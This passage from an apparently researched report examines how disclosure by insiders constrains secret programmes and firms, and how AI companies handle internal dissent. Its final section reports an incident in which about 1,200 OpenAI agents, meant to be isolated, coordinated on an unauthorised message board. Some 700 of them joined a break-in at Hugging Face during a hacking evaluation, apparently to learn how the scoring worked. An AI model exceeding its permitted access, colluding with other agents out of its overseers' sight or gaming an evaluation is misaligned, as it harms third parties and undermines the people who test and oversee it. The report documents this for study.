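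His defection initially made the Soviet government more determined to hide the programme. Hoffman (2010) published internal Kremlin papers from these months in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict the country's past statements that it had never had biological weapons, and the ministry withdrew the idea.

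On 14 May 1990, the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a formal joint protest about the Soviet biological weapons programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, the senior official in charge of military industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a selective and misleading account of the programme. Over the following weeks the US Secretary of State, James Baker, twice gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on what the Americans knew, and President Bush raised the matter privately with Gorbachev. Shevardnadze's prepared reply that August was "We have no biological weapons."

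Gorbachev nevertheless invited British and American experts to visit. They chose four institutes that Pasechnik had known well and visited them in January 1991. Kelly writes that the long negotiations beforehand had given officials time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories by falsely claiming a quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's former institute, the hosts said that some milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived.

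After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in April 1992 that the weapons programme had existed, and banned it. That year a second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, reached the United States. He had spent 17 years in Biopreparat, he writes in *Biohazard*, and had risen to deputy director, so he had a wider view of it than Pasechnik. He had also been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits and could confirm that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors.

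In August 1992 the British and American governments wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister that some of the work was continuing, apparently without Yeltsin's knowledge. Urban obtained the letter, which described efforts to mass-produce a strain of plague resistant to 16 antibiotics. In September the three countries signed an agreement that opened Russia's non-military biological sites to visits at any time. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the agreement left access to military sites to working groups.

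In 1993 and 1994 inspectors returned to Obolensk and visited three new sites, where they found rooms built for filling weapons. The negotiators never agreed on access to the military sites. Russia insisted on visiting Western facilities in return, including two that belonged to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the drug industry's anger over this contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a system of inspections for the whole treaty. The talks with Russia ended in 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that Washington didn't answer.

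Pasechnik's testimony therefore had some effect, though it's hard to say how much. It led to the visits, which confirmed what he had said and encouraged Yeltsin to confess. Workers dismantled some equipment at Obolensk, and two other plants switched to different work. Kelly doesn't know whether the inspections caused these changes, and he notes that Russia's economic crisis was forcing institutes to find civilian business anyway. Many of Biopreparat's senior directors kept their jobs.

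The military side of the programme stayed hidden. Zilinskas reports that Yeltsin tried to close it, but the defence ministry secretly kept its institutes running. He also reports that under Vladimir Putin the government resumed denying that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive programme. Outsiders still can't tell what the three military institutes do.

### Why exposure didn't end Israel's programme

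Vanunu had better evidence than Pasechnik. He had worked for nine years in an underground weapons plant at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and brought out 60 photographs, according to MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986). The Sunday Times had nuclear scientists check his account before publishing it in *Revealed*, including Theodore Taylor, who had designed American atomic bombs. The scientists calculated that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons, about ten times earlier estimates.

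Vanunu believed that Israel's nuclear arsenal was dangerous, that the public had never agreed to it and that disclosure would help bring peace to the Middle East, as Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu* explains. Israeli agents abducted him. A court tried him behind closed doors and sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage, according to Segula's *October 5 1986*. Since his release in 2004, the authorities have often rearrested him for breaking restrictions on his speech and movement. Israel still refuses to confirm or deny that it has nuclear weapons. Bush's *The Nuclear Whistle Blower* gives estimates of 80 to 400 warheads for its current arsenal.

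The governments with the most influence over Israel already knew the main secret. The National Security Archive's *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* documents that American officials discovered the Dimona project around 1960 and were dismayed by Israel's cover stories. The historian Avner Cohen cites a 1974 American intelligence estimate that confirmed Israel had nuclear weapons. Vanunu revealed the scale of the arsenal and, as *Israel's nuclear ambiguity* points out, gave the story an identifiable source. Neither gave the United States a new reason to object to weapons it had tolerated for years.

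Other governments had reasons to keep quiet. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, most Western leaders didn't want to press Israel about nuclear weapons while they were asking it to give up territory to the Palestinians. Israel had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu hadn't exposed a breach of the treaty, and inspectors had no right to visit Dimona. Because the Israeli government admitted nothing, its allies could deal with it as they had before.

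The disclosure may even have helped the programme. Most foreign governments raised their estimates of Israel's arsenal after the article appeared, though the United States didn't accept the newspaper's full figure. The higher estimates made Israel's nuclear deterrent more credible. A state that wants its enemies to fear a weapon can gain from a leak it would never have authorised, as long as its allies don't punish it.

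### What Snowden changed in law and inside the NSA

Snowden's first published disclosure, in June 2013, was a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. The records showed which numbers had been in contact and for how long, but not what anyone said. Three months earlier, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, had told a Senate committee that the agency did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Officials soon acknowledged that the order was genuine, so hardly anyone had to rely on Snowden's word for the facts.

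A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, and in June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended it. After that, phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed a court's approval to search them. PRISM, which collects foreigners' communications from American internet companies, continued, and Congress renewed the law behind it in 2018 and 2024.

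The phone records programme that the government had given up was the one it could most easily spare. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an official watchdog, said it had found no terrorist threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. The board had a much higher opinion of the surveillance that includes PRISM.

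The changes inside the agency came sooner and didn't need a new law. Within weeks of the first stories, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators, the technical staff who, like Snowden, could reach files across a network. The rule was narrower than the one in *Snowdenizing UFAI*, because it didn't require every analyst to find a partner before opening a document. In August Alexander said he planned to replace about 90% of the agency's roughly 1,000 system administrators with automated systems. Fewer people would then be able to copy its files, and everyone else's work wouldn't slow down.

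There is little public evidence of how much these precautions hindered the NSA, which hasn't published a figure for lost time or lost recruits. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2016 that the agency still hadn't effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access, so the precautions were probably less of a burden than the announcements implied. They also provided less protection. That year the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking classified material home for about two decades, including after Snowden's disclosures.

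Vetting did become much slower. The government's backlog of background investigations passed 700,000 cases in 2018, and agencies had to wait for people they wanted to hire. Snowden's leak wasn't the only cause. In 2014 the government stopped using USIS, the contractor that had vetted him, after a cyberattack on the company and accusations that it had faked some of its checks. Losing USIS removed much of the capacity to carry out investigations. The Snowden case therefore supports Assange's claim that leaders respond to leaks by adding precautions, but it doesn't show that the precautions crippled the agency.

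### When a disclosure constrains a programme

These four cases can't show how often disclosure works, because they were chosen for being famous and well documented. Secrets that nobody exposed are missing from the record, and some of them may have belonged to the programmes that handled secrecy best. Comparing the four cases can only suggest what made a difference in them.

To constrain a programme, the information had to reach someone who had power over it and hadn't already decided to tolerate it. Pasechnik's evidence reached two governments whose goodwill Gorbachev badly needed, and Snowden's reached voters, judges and members of Congress who hadn't known what the NSA was doing. Vanunu reached a worldwide audience, but the American government had known about Dimona for a quarter of a century and had tolerated it. The journalist whom Rayburn silenced could have told the public about the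 bomb, but Americans probably wouldn't have wanted to stop it in the middle of a war.

Exposure also had more effect when the programme was breaking a rule. Britain and the United States could demand an explanation from Moscow because all three countries had special responsibilities under the biological weapons treaty. The court that ruled against the NSA could compare the phone programme with a statute. Vanunu could only argue that Israel's arsenal was wrong. An insider at an AI company who reveals a dangerous but lawful project would be in much the same position as Vanunu.

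Good evidence was not always enough. Vanunu had photographs, but his disclosure changed very little. Pasechnik's great advantage was that he could tell inspectors which buildings to visit and what they should find there, so they could more easily tell when officials' excuses were lies. A second insider then confirmed his account. Kelly saw a similar pattern in Iraq, which denied having biological weapons until an important defector described them, and then admitted to only part of the programme.

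Even a successful disclosure exposed little beyond what the insider knew. Pasechnik and Alibek both came from Biopreparat, and the sites that foreigners got to see were Biopreparat's. The military institutes had told Biopreparat's staff as little as possible. Compartmentalisation failed to keep the programme secret, but it probably protected the most sensitive part. The people pressing Russia also had to persist for years, and by the mid-1990s Western leaders had other things to ask of it.

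The risk of exposure seems to have mattered before these programmes began as well. Zilinskas lists a high probability of keeping the work secret among the six factors behind the Soviet Union's decision to expand its biological weapons programme in the early 1970s. He infers this from interviews and memoirs, because the official papers are still classified. If he's right, Soviet leaders considered the chance of a leak and judged it low enough to go ahead, and it took about 16 years for anyone to prove them wrong.

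## Does the threat of disclosure change how managers and staff behave?

Economists can study the threat of disclosure better in companies than in secret weapons programmes, because companies publish accounts, pay taxes and often have a share price. Studies of companies suggest that managers behave better when staff might expose them, at least where the misconduct is fraud or tax evasion. There is less evidence about staff, because nobody records decisions not to report misconduct.

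### Firms that have already faced a complaint

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared firms that whistleblowers had accused with similar firms that had no known accusation. The 317 accused firms were all large and publicly traded, according to Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*. Between 2003 and 2010, someone at each had complained of retaliation to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that handles many such complaints. For at least two years afterwards, the accused firms had fewer accounting irregularities than the others and were less aggressive in reducing their taxes. Wilde thinks a complaint warns managers that regulators may start looking at them more closely.

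The study's main weakness is how it selected firms. Wilde could include whistleblowers only if they had filed a retaliation complaint, so he missed people who reported a problem and faced no retaliation. *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, by the American watchdog group POGO, adds that the accused firms were already more likely to misreport. Some of them might have improved anyway, since a better year often follows a very bad one. Comparing them with similar firms can only partly correct for this.

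Managers have reason to fear an accusation. Share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around a public allegation, according to *Whistle Blowing Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences*, and by 7.3% when managers were accused of manipulating earnings. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, found that penalties were higher and executives' prison sentences longer when a whistleblower was involved. Whistleblowers may come forward in the worst cases, which would have brought heavy penalties anyway. But a manager who believes that whistleblowers make the punishment worse will still expect to lose more from exposure.

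### The threat without a complaint

The firms Wilde studied had already faced a whistleblower, so they can't show what the mere possibility of one does. Berger and Lee tested this using a US programme, begun in 2011, that rewards people who report securities fraud. The programme covered every listed company at almost the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But some states already had laws that let whistleblowers sue over fraud that harmed the state's pension fund, so the threat was new only for companies in which those funds hadn't invested.

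Berger and Lee estimated each company's probability of fraud with the F-score, a formula that detects signs of manipulation in published accounts. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, their sample included more than 1,800 companies between 2008 and 2014. Once the programme began, the estimated probability fell by 12% to 22% more in the newly exposed companies than in the others. The earlier state laws had reduced it by a similar 11.5%, and by more where whistleblowers stood to earn more.

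The F-score measures how suspicious a company's accounts look, not proven fraud, so a lower score could also mean that managers learned to make their accounts look less suspicious. Berger and Lee combine their result with an estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud, and calculate that the programme prevents fraud at 1.9% of them. That figure is reliable only if real fraud falls in line with the score.

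According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?*, companies took two to three years on average to react to the state laws. An AI company can build and replace several models in that time.

Israel's experience suggests that a threat can work even when the authorities can barely carry it out. In February 2013 the government opened a hotline for tips about tax evasion and advertised it heavily. Amir, Lazar and Levi (2018) found in *The deterrent effect of whistleblowing on tax collections* that tax collections rose significantly, although the tips themselves brought in little or nothing. Eighteen months later, Israel's State Comptroller reported that the tax authority didn't have enough staff to process the tips, according to the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy. Fear of informants is a plausible explanation for the extra revenue, but the advertising may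 have prompted people to pay for other reasons. The effect would probably fade if taxpayers learned that nobody was reading the tips.

### What one leak did to other banks

In 2002 Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, copied confidential customer files. He later sold German intelligence a disc of data on the bank's German customers for about €4.2 million. The public found out on 14 February 2008, when police raided the premises of Klaus Zumwinkel, the head of Deutsche Post, and detained him on charges of tax evasion. This was apparently the first data leak from a tax haven.

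In *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, Johannesen and Stolper (2021) used the leak to study banks that had no leak of their own. In the 2017 version, they compare foreign-owned deposits in 15 tax havens with those in 23 other banking centres, which were more willing to share information with foreign tax authorities. Deposits in the two groups had grown at much the same rate before the leak. In the first quarter of 2008, deposits in the havens almost stopped growing while those in the other centres kept rising, which opened a gap of more than ten percentage points. Deposits that banks held with one another showed no such gap, so a general crisis among haven banks is an unlikely explanation.

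Quarterly totals are crude, so Johannesen and Stolper also looked at daily share prices. Their main sample was 38 Swiss banks (or their parent groups) that later either faced US investigations for helping Americans evade tax or admitted tax-related offences. They estimated how each group of shares would normally move with the European market, then measured how far its actual movement differed from that estimate over four trading days, starting on the day of the raid.

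| Banks | Share price change beyond the normal movement |
|---|---|
| All 38 with known links to tax evasion | −2.2% |
| The 8 that US authorities investigated | −6.1% |
| The 30 that came forward voluntarily | −1.2% |
| Swiss banks with no known links | +0.1% |

Weighted by bank size, the average loss was about 3%, or $27 billion. The investigated banks lost the most, and investors presumably had some idea at the time which banks depended on tax evaders. This makes it hard to attribute the fall to unrelated news.

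Twelve later leaks, including the Panama Papers, had much weaker effects. Deposits in havens fell by about 2.5 points relative to those elsewhere, and share prices moved very little. The later leaks attracted about as many internet searches as the first, so a lack of attention doesn't explain the difference. Johannesen and Stolper think bankers and customers learned from the first leak that leaks were possible, and so learned little from the later ones.

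The deposit figures don't show how much tax evasion stopped. Deposits were only about a quarter of the wealth that havens managed, and depositors may have moved their money into shares or hidden it elsewhere. Kieber also gave the authorities the names of people who had broken the law, so a leak that didn't expose anyone to prosecution might have deterred other banks much less.

### Who exposes fraud, and what rewards do

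Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one. Excluding cases that came out through a company's own governance, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%, although finding fraud is much closer to their job.

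The 17% may be too low, because Dyck and colleagues can't rule out that employees secretly tipped off some of the journalists and investors who were credited. They also count only whoever first prompted the exposure of a fraud, so they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing the Enron scandal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

Money seems to make employees much more likely to report fraud. US law lets people who report fraud against the government claim 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and the government pays for much of American healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found that neither heavy regulation nor fewer layers of management explained the gap. Rewards also didn't seem to attract bad cases, since a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in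 healthcare than in other industries.

The numbers are small, with only 27 employee whistleblowers in total, and undetected frauds are missing. The data show who exposed the known frauds, but not how much fraud the rewards prevented.

The same 27 cases show why most employees might prefer to stay silent. More than a third of the whistleblowers hid their identities. Of those whose names came out, 82% said that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Many moved to another industry, and often another town, to escape harassment. These employees chose to speak, so those who stayed silent may have expected even worse treatment.

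Outsiders who depend on a company for business also risk losing it if they expose wrongdoing. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way. The auditors who exposed fraud didn't clearly win new clients to make up for the loss. An evaluator that needs an AI company's permission to test its models has similar reason to worry about losing access, even if the company can't fire any of its staff.

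### How a manager can keep reports rare

If employees expect punishment, a regulator may hear nothing from a company that is behaving very badly. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) uses a model to work out what the regulator should do about this. In the model, an employee sees how a manager behaves and can report it to a regulator or board that can step in. The manager can't read the report but can see whether an investigation follows, and threatens to punish the employee if one does.

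A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose an employee who sees wrongdoing would accept a loss of up to 10 to report it. The regulator investigates after every report and never without one, so an investigation proves that the employee talked. The manager only needs to threaten a punishment slightly worse than 10 to keep the employee silent. No investigation follows, so the manager never has to carry out the threat.

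A company where managers frighten staff into silence about wrongdoing looks the same from outside as one where nothing is wrong, because neither produces any reports. In a 2013 draft of their model, Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the first case "silent corruption". A regulator that treated a lack of complaints as evidence of good conduct would rate the most frightening managers highest.

Now suppose the regulator investigates 75% of the time after a report and 25% of the time without one. Speaking up raises the chance of an investigation by only 50 percentage points, so it also raises the chance of punishment by only 50 points. If the punishment is R, the employee's expected extra loss from reporting is:

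(0.75 − 0.25) × R = 0.5R

To keep the employee silent, the manager must now threaten a punishment of more than 20. If the manager can inflict a loss of at most 15, the threat fails and the employee reports. Even a manager who could inflict a loss of 25 would have to punish a silent employee whenever a routine investigation happened, or staff would stop believing the threat. Those punishments could bring lawsuits and drive away loyal people.

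This is why Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a regulator who responds too closely to reports can stop employees from making them. In the 2014 version, they suggest getting employees to complain first and then increasing enforcement, without letting an investigation reveal any more about who complained. In the example, the regulator could begin with a few investigations, some after a complaint and some without one, and raise both rates by the same proportion as reports came in.

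This policy leaves a quarter of the reports in the example uninvestigated, which would be hard to defend if one of them concerned a dangerous AI model. The regulator could instead investigate after every report and half the time without one. The gap between the two rates is still 50 percentage points, so the manager again has to threaten more than 20. The regulator would have to carry out many more routine investigations, but embedded evaluators could make these easier because they would already have reasons to ask questions.

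A tip as precise as Pasechnik's can also expose its source, a risk the example leaves out. If an investigator goes straight to one file that four people have read, the manager will have four suspects, even if there have been many routine investigations. An investigator can hide the source by asking for a lot of other material too, but this takes more work and warns anyone who wants to destroy the file.

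Having several potential whistleblowers doesn't necessarily make reports credible or deter abuse. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person in power who may abuse several others, each of whom decides whether to report it. Each is more willing to report if the others are likely to. But when the punishment for abuse is very heavy, someone who abuses one person has more reason to leave the rest alone, so a real victim can expect less support. In the model, reports can then become almost uninformative, and abuse becomes more likely. One remedy is a lighter punishment. An AI researcher who alone saw a failed test would also struggle to find a second witness, though the theory's assumption that one abuse makes others less likely doesn't apply to model failures.

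### What colleagues learn from one case

Employees learn from a visible case whether speaking up works and what happens to the person who does it. Suppose an employee values stopping a dangerous project at 100 and losing their job at −80, and puts the chance of each at 30% if they report the project. The expected gain is 30 and the expected loss is 24, so they report. If they first see a colleague speak up and get fired without achieving anything, they might raise the chance of dismissal to 60%. The expected loss is then 48, and they stay silent. If the colleague had been fired but had stopped a project, the employee might also have raised the chance of success to 60%. The expected gain would then be 60, and they would still report.

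A firing can either silence people or encourage them to speak up, depending on what else they see. The best recent measurement of encouragement comes from *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025), which found that after OSHA issued a press release about misconduct at a workplace, tips from nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%. The increase was larger when the release described misconduct that a whistleblower had reported, or when the news covered it. The extra tips led to more inspections and fewer injuries.

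The effect was also larger in counties where the law protected employees better, which suggests that fear keeps some people quiet elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections in a 2002 US law had led more employees to expose fraud, but their data ended only two years later. Some of the increase in the OSHA result may have come from workers learning where to complain rather than becoming more willing to speak up, because a press release gives them that information as well as showing that complaints work.

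Even a 15% increase would do little by itself to expose a secret project. If 100 people each have a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, raising each person's chance by 15% increases the overall risk of a leak from 9.5% to 10.9%. If a colleague's dismissal instead halved each person's chance, the overall risk would fall to 4.9%.

How much a dismissal silences people is harder to measure. Tips may fall because staff are afraid, because managers have stopped misbehaving, or because the people most willing to complain have left. The company and the dismissed employee also tend to disagree about the reason for the dismissal. Colleagues who can't tell whether it was for raising a concern or for breaking a confidentiality rule may avoid both.

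Punishing whistleblowers can therefore silence people who would have used only an approved channel. Korbak's remark about frightened former colleagues at OpenAI fits this pattern, but it is one person's account, as is the anonymous survey answer that Wilson and colleagues quoted. A more useful survey would ask a representative sample at several companies whether they had seen something dangerous, whom they told, and what happened to the last colleague who spoke up.

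### Do these findings apply to AI companies?

The intimidation model seems to fit AI companies well. Few people understand a given safety test or training method, and managers know who those people are. If a board or regulator suddenly asks about it, managers have only a few people to suspect. Working at a larger company doesn't protect a whistleblower much more if only one team knows the secret.

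It is less clear whether the small number of employers makes AI researchers easier to frighten. The lawyer of a whistleblower at Xerox told reporters that his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again". A researcher whom the leading AI companies refused to hire might have nowhere else to do the same work. But these companies compete fiercely for talent, and a well-known researcher may be able to find another job quickly. Dyck and colleagues found a similar pattern among financial analysts. Half of those who exposed a fraud held a top industry ranking, compared with about a tenth of the other analysts covering the same companies. Either investors listened only to analysts with a reputation, or only those analysts could risk speaking out. Junior AI staff would be at a disadvantage in both respects.

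High pay at AI companies also makes the healthcare result harder to copy. Three of the whistleblowers in that study received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waiting five to ten years. Rewards that large might persuade someone to risk AI company shares worth millions. But the government paid them from money it had recovered from fraud, and a company that secretly trains a dangerous model may not owe the government any money that could fund a reward.

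The evidence on deterrence is the hardest to apply to AI labs. The law defines fraud, so a manager who fears exposure for it knows roughly what to stop doing, and the company's accounts will later give outsiders some idea of whether they stopped. An AI manager who fears a leak about a dangerous model could make the model safer, but could also cancel the test that would have revealed the danger or tell fewer people the result. No public measure would distinguish these responses, whereas the F-score is at least an attempt to detect fraud from a company's accounts.

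AI companies have also seen leaks before. If they are like the banks, another leak will change their expectations much less than the first did. A different kind of case might have a larger effect, such as the first in which an insider's evidence leads a government to halt a project. Kieber's disc frightened bankers who had never heard of him, because the police had acted on it.

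## How do AI companies handle dissent that stays inside?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on how staff can report dangers. Google, Meta and xAI also have rules but keep most details private. These internal channels give employees less reason to leak if managers take their warnings seriously. Their common weakness is that a report may end up with the executives whose decision prompted it.

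### Who receives a report

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from AI safety concerns, such as weak safeguards against misuse or a breach of the company's own safety framework. Staff can take either kind to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages and can use to reply to someone without learning who they are. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith, and it counts deliberately isolating a person as retaliation. Staff may also go to a regulator or to Congress without telling the company first.

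OpenAI aims to reply to misconduct reports within two business days, and an investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved. For safety reports, Compliance works with experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, Compliance can treat the matter as a business decision and take no further action. It can also pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee "as appropriate". OpenAI sets no deadline for this review and says it is not a formal investigation.

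OpenAI's reason for this procedure is that safety questions need a lot of context and people can disagree about them in good faith. That is true, and a compliance officer is in no position to overrule the chief scientist on how a model works. But the procedure offers little to an employee who thinks the right people had all the facts and still made a reckless choice.

Anthropic lists three channels for its staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models. Its published whistleblowing policy covers only these breaches. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI insiders and campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes the process in *Anthropic Publishes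 Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, and complaints about that officer go to Anthropic's president.

Much of what outsiders know about the other three companies comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine AI developers using public documents and a survey. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, but Google's code of conduct explains how staff can raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Meta told the institute that it was writing new rules for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its safety framework. xAI said in an earlier survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025) that it had a policy but did not publish it. It has also said that its staff can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

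| Company | Who receives a safety report | Can it be anonymous? | Does it reach the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Compliance team | Yes | If Compliance passes it on |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | The institute found no separate channel for complaints about executives |
| Google | Contacts in its code of conduct | Unclear | Apparently, for complaints about executives |
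| Meta (planned rules) | A governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | Yes | Not mentioned |
| xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public |

None of the five regularly publishes how often staff use its channel or what happens afterwards. Anthropic has come closest: it has committed to monitoring its system and once gave METR some informal figures on its use. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies in 2025, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which didn't name the company.

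Even a published total of internal reports would be hard to interpret, because frightened staff don't file them. The share filed anonymously would be more informative, because people who trust the company have less reason to hide their names.

### How good are the policies?

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 features, and gave a zero wherever it had no information. In July 2026 Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Every company got zero for measuring whether its system works and for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation.

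The differences between the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for letting investigators correspond with an anonymous reporter, although OpenAI's policy describes exactly that. Full marks there would raise its average to about 5.6. But the institute also gave OpenAI full marks for prompt replies, and the deadlines for replying appear only in the procedure for misconduct. Without those marks, its average would fall by 0.8.

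Google's scores are based largely on what it told the institute about a policy outsiders can't read. Google received a 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other channels fail. Anthropic also received a 10 on this measure in the previous edition, Future of Life Institute (2025), when its policy was still private, but it received a zero once the institute could read the published text. A company can apparently score better by describing a private policy than by publishing it.

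Most of the companies have improved on paper since that edition, which gave Google 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Meta's average more than doubled, but the company also answered the survey this time, so some of the rise may reflect better disclosure rather than better protection. The institute also says Meta undermines its own policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

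Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its expert reviewers share its worries. This matters more for the index's overall grades, which those reviewers set, than for the whistleblowing marks, which readers can check against any policies that are public. xAI's low mark is partly due to its not answering the 2026 survey.

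In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company and found that it at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI had discussed those recommendations with OpenAI's leaders, who said they were already revising the policy. AIWI still found no way to appeal, no clear evidence that Compliance is independent of executives, and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. The Future of Life Institute, however, gave OpenAI full marks on that last point. Since two groups of specialists disagree about whether the policy lets staff bypass senior leaders, employees are probably unsure too.

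AIWI also warns staff to consult an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious internally. American employers can usually dismiss people at will, so a promise in a company policy may not be enforceable. In its note on Anthropic, AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers and 95% of people in documented retaliation cases had reported internally first.

Suppose both figures described the same 100 whistleblowers, 20 of whom faced retaliation. Of the 75 who reported internally, 19 (about 25%) would have faced retaliation, compared with one (4%) of the other 25. The figures actually describe different groups, so the sixfold gap is only a rough guide. Part of the explanation may be that a company can't punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about, which is the best argument for a truly anonymous reporting line.

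### Debate, letters and the threat to leave

Much of the dissent inside AI companies never goes through a reporting line. In the summer of 2026, for example, Balesni, a 27-year-old OpenAI employee, posted a proposal against building opaque models in an internal chat channel. The channel included about two dozen staff, among them the chief scientist, whose plans he wanted to change. Few industries give employees his age such easy access to senior leaders.

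Leading researchers also have unusual bargaining power because so few people can do their jobs. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after could command pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers and other employees told her that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

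OpenAI says it ultimately bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources add that executives were responding to a political backlash against AI and wanted to shape rules they now thought inevitable. These influences are hard to separate, but the changes fit Hirschman's point that leaders listen more to people who can leave. OpenAI's dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang in October suggested that even well-known researchers can't rely on their bargaining power.

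Staff can also use their power against the people meant to supervise the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because he had misled it. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and a director, had reportedly listed 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. The board therefore acted partly on an insider's evidence, as advocates of internal reporting want boards to do.

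About 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. They threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within days. Transformer noted that Kokotajlo and three other employees known for their safety concerns appeared not to have signed. One of them, Jan Leike, had nevertheless called on the board to resign.

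The staff may have signed the letter without weighing the evidence against Altman, because the board had told them very little. Many also owned equity that might have lost most of its value if the company had fallen apart. But the outcome shows that a board can do little with a confidential warning if it can't explain its actions to employees who can leave together.

A later investigation concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The Washington Post reported that the investigators had given employees no way to share information confidentially. OpenAI (2026) dates the launch of its Integrity Line to the following month but does not say whether the launch was connected to the investigation.

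"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development, was received very differently. At launch it had at least 1,100 signatories, including people who help run the companies. By September, after Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, both Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had endorsed the idea of pacing.

OpenAI and Anthropic had each already backed the option of slowing or pausing development before the letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's July report, so the letter probably did not change their minds. Both attached heavy conditions, mainly that other well-resourced companies, including those in China, stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The letter asked the US government for help and did not require any company to stop first, so executives could support it without losing ground to a rival. A petition asking OpenAI to halt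 its own next training run would have been a harder test of how the company treats dissent.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI faced a harder test of that kind over its own safety monitoring. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to work out how the evaluation's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers.

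Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

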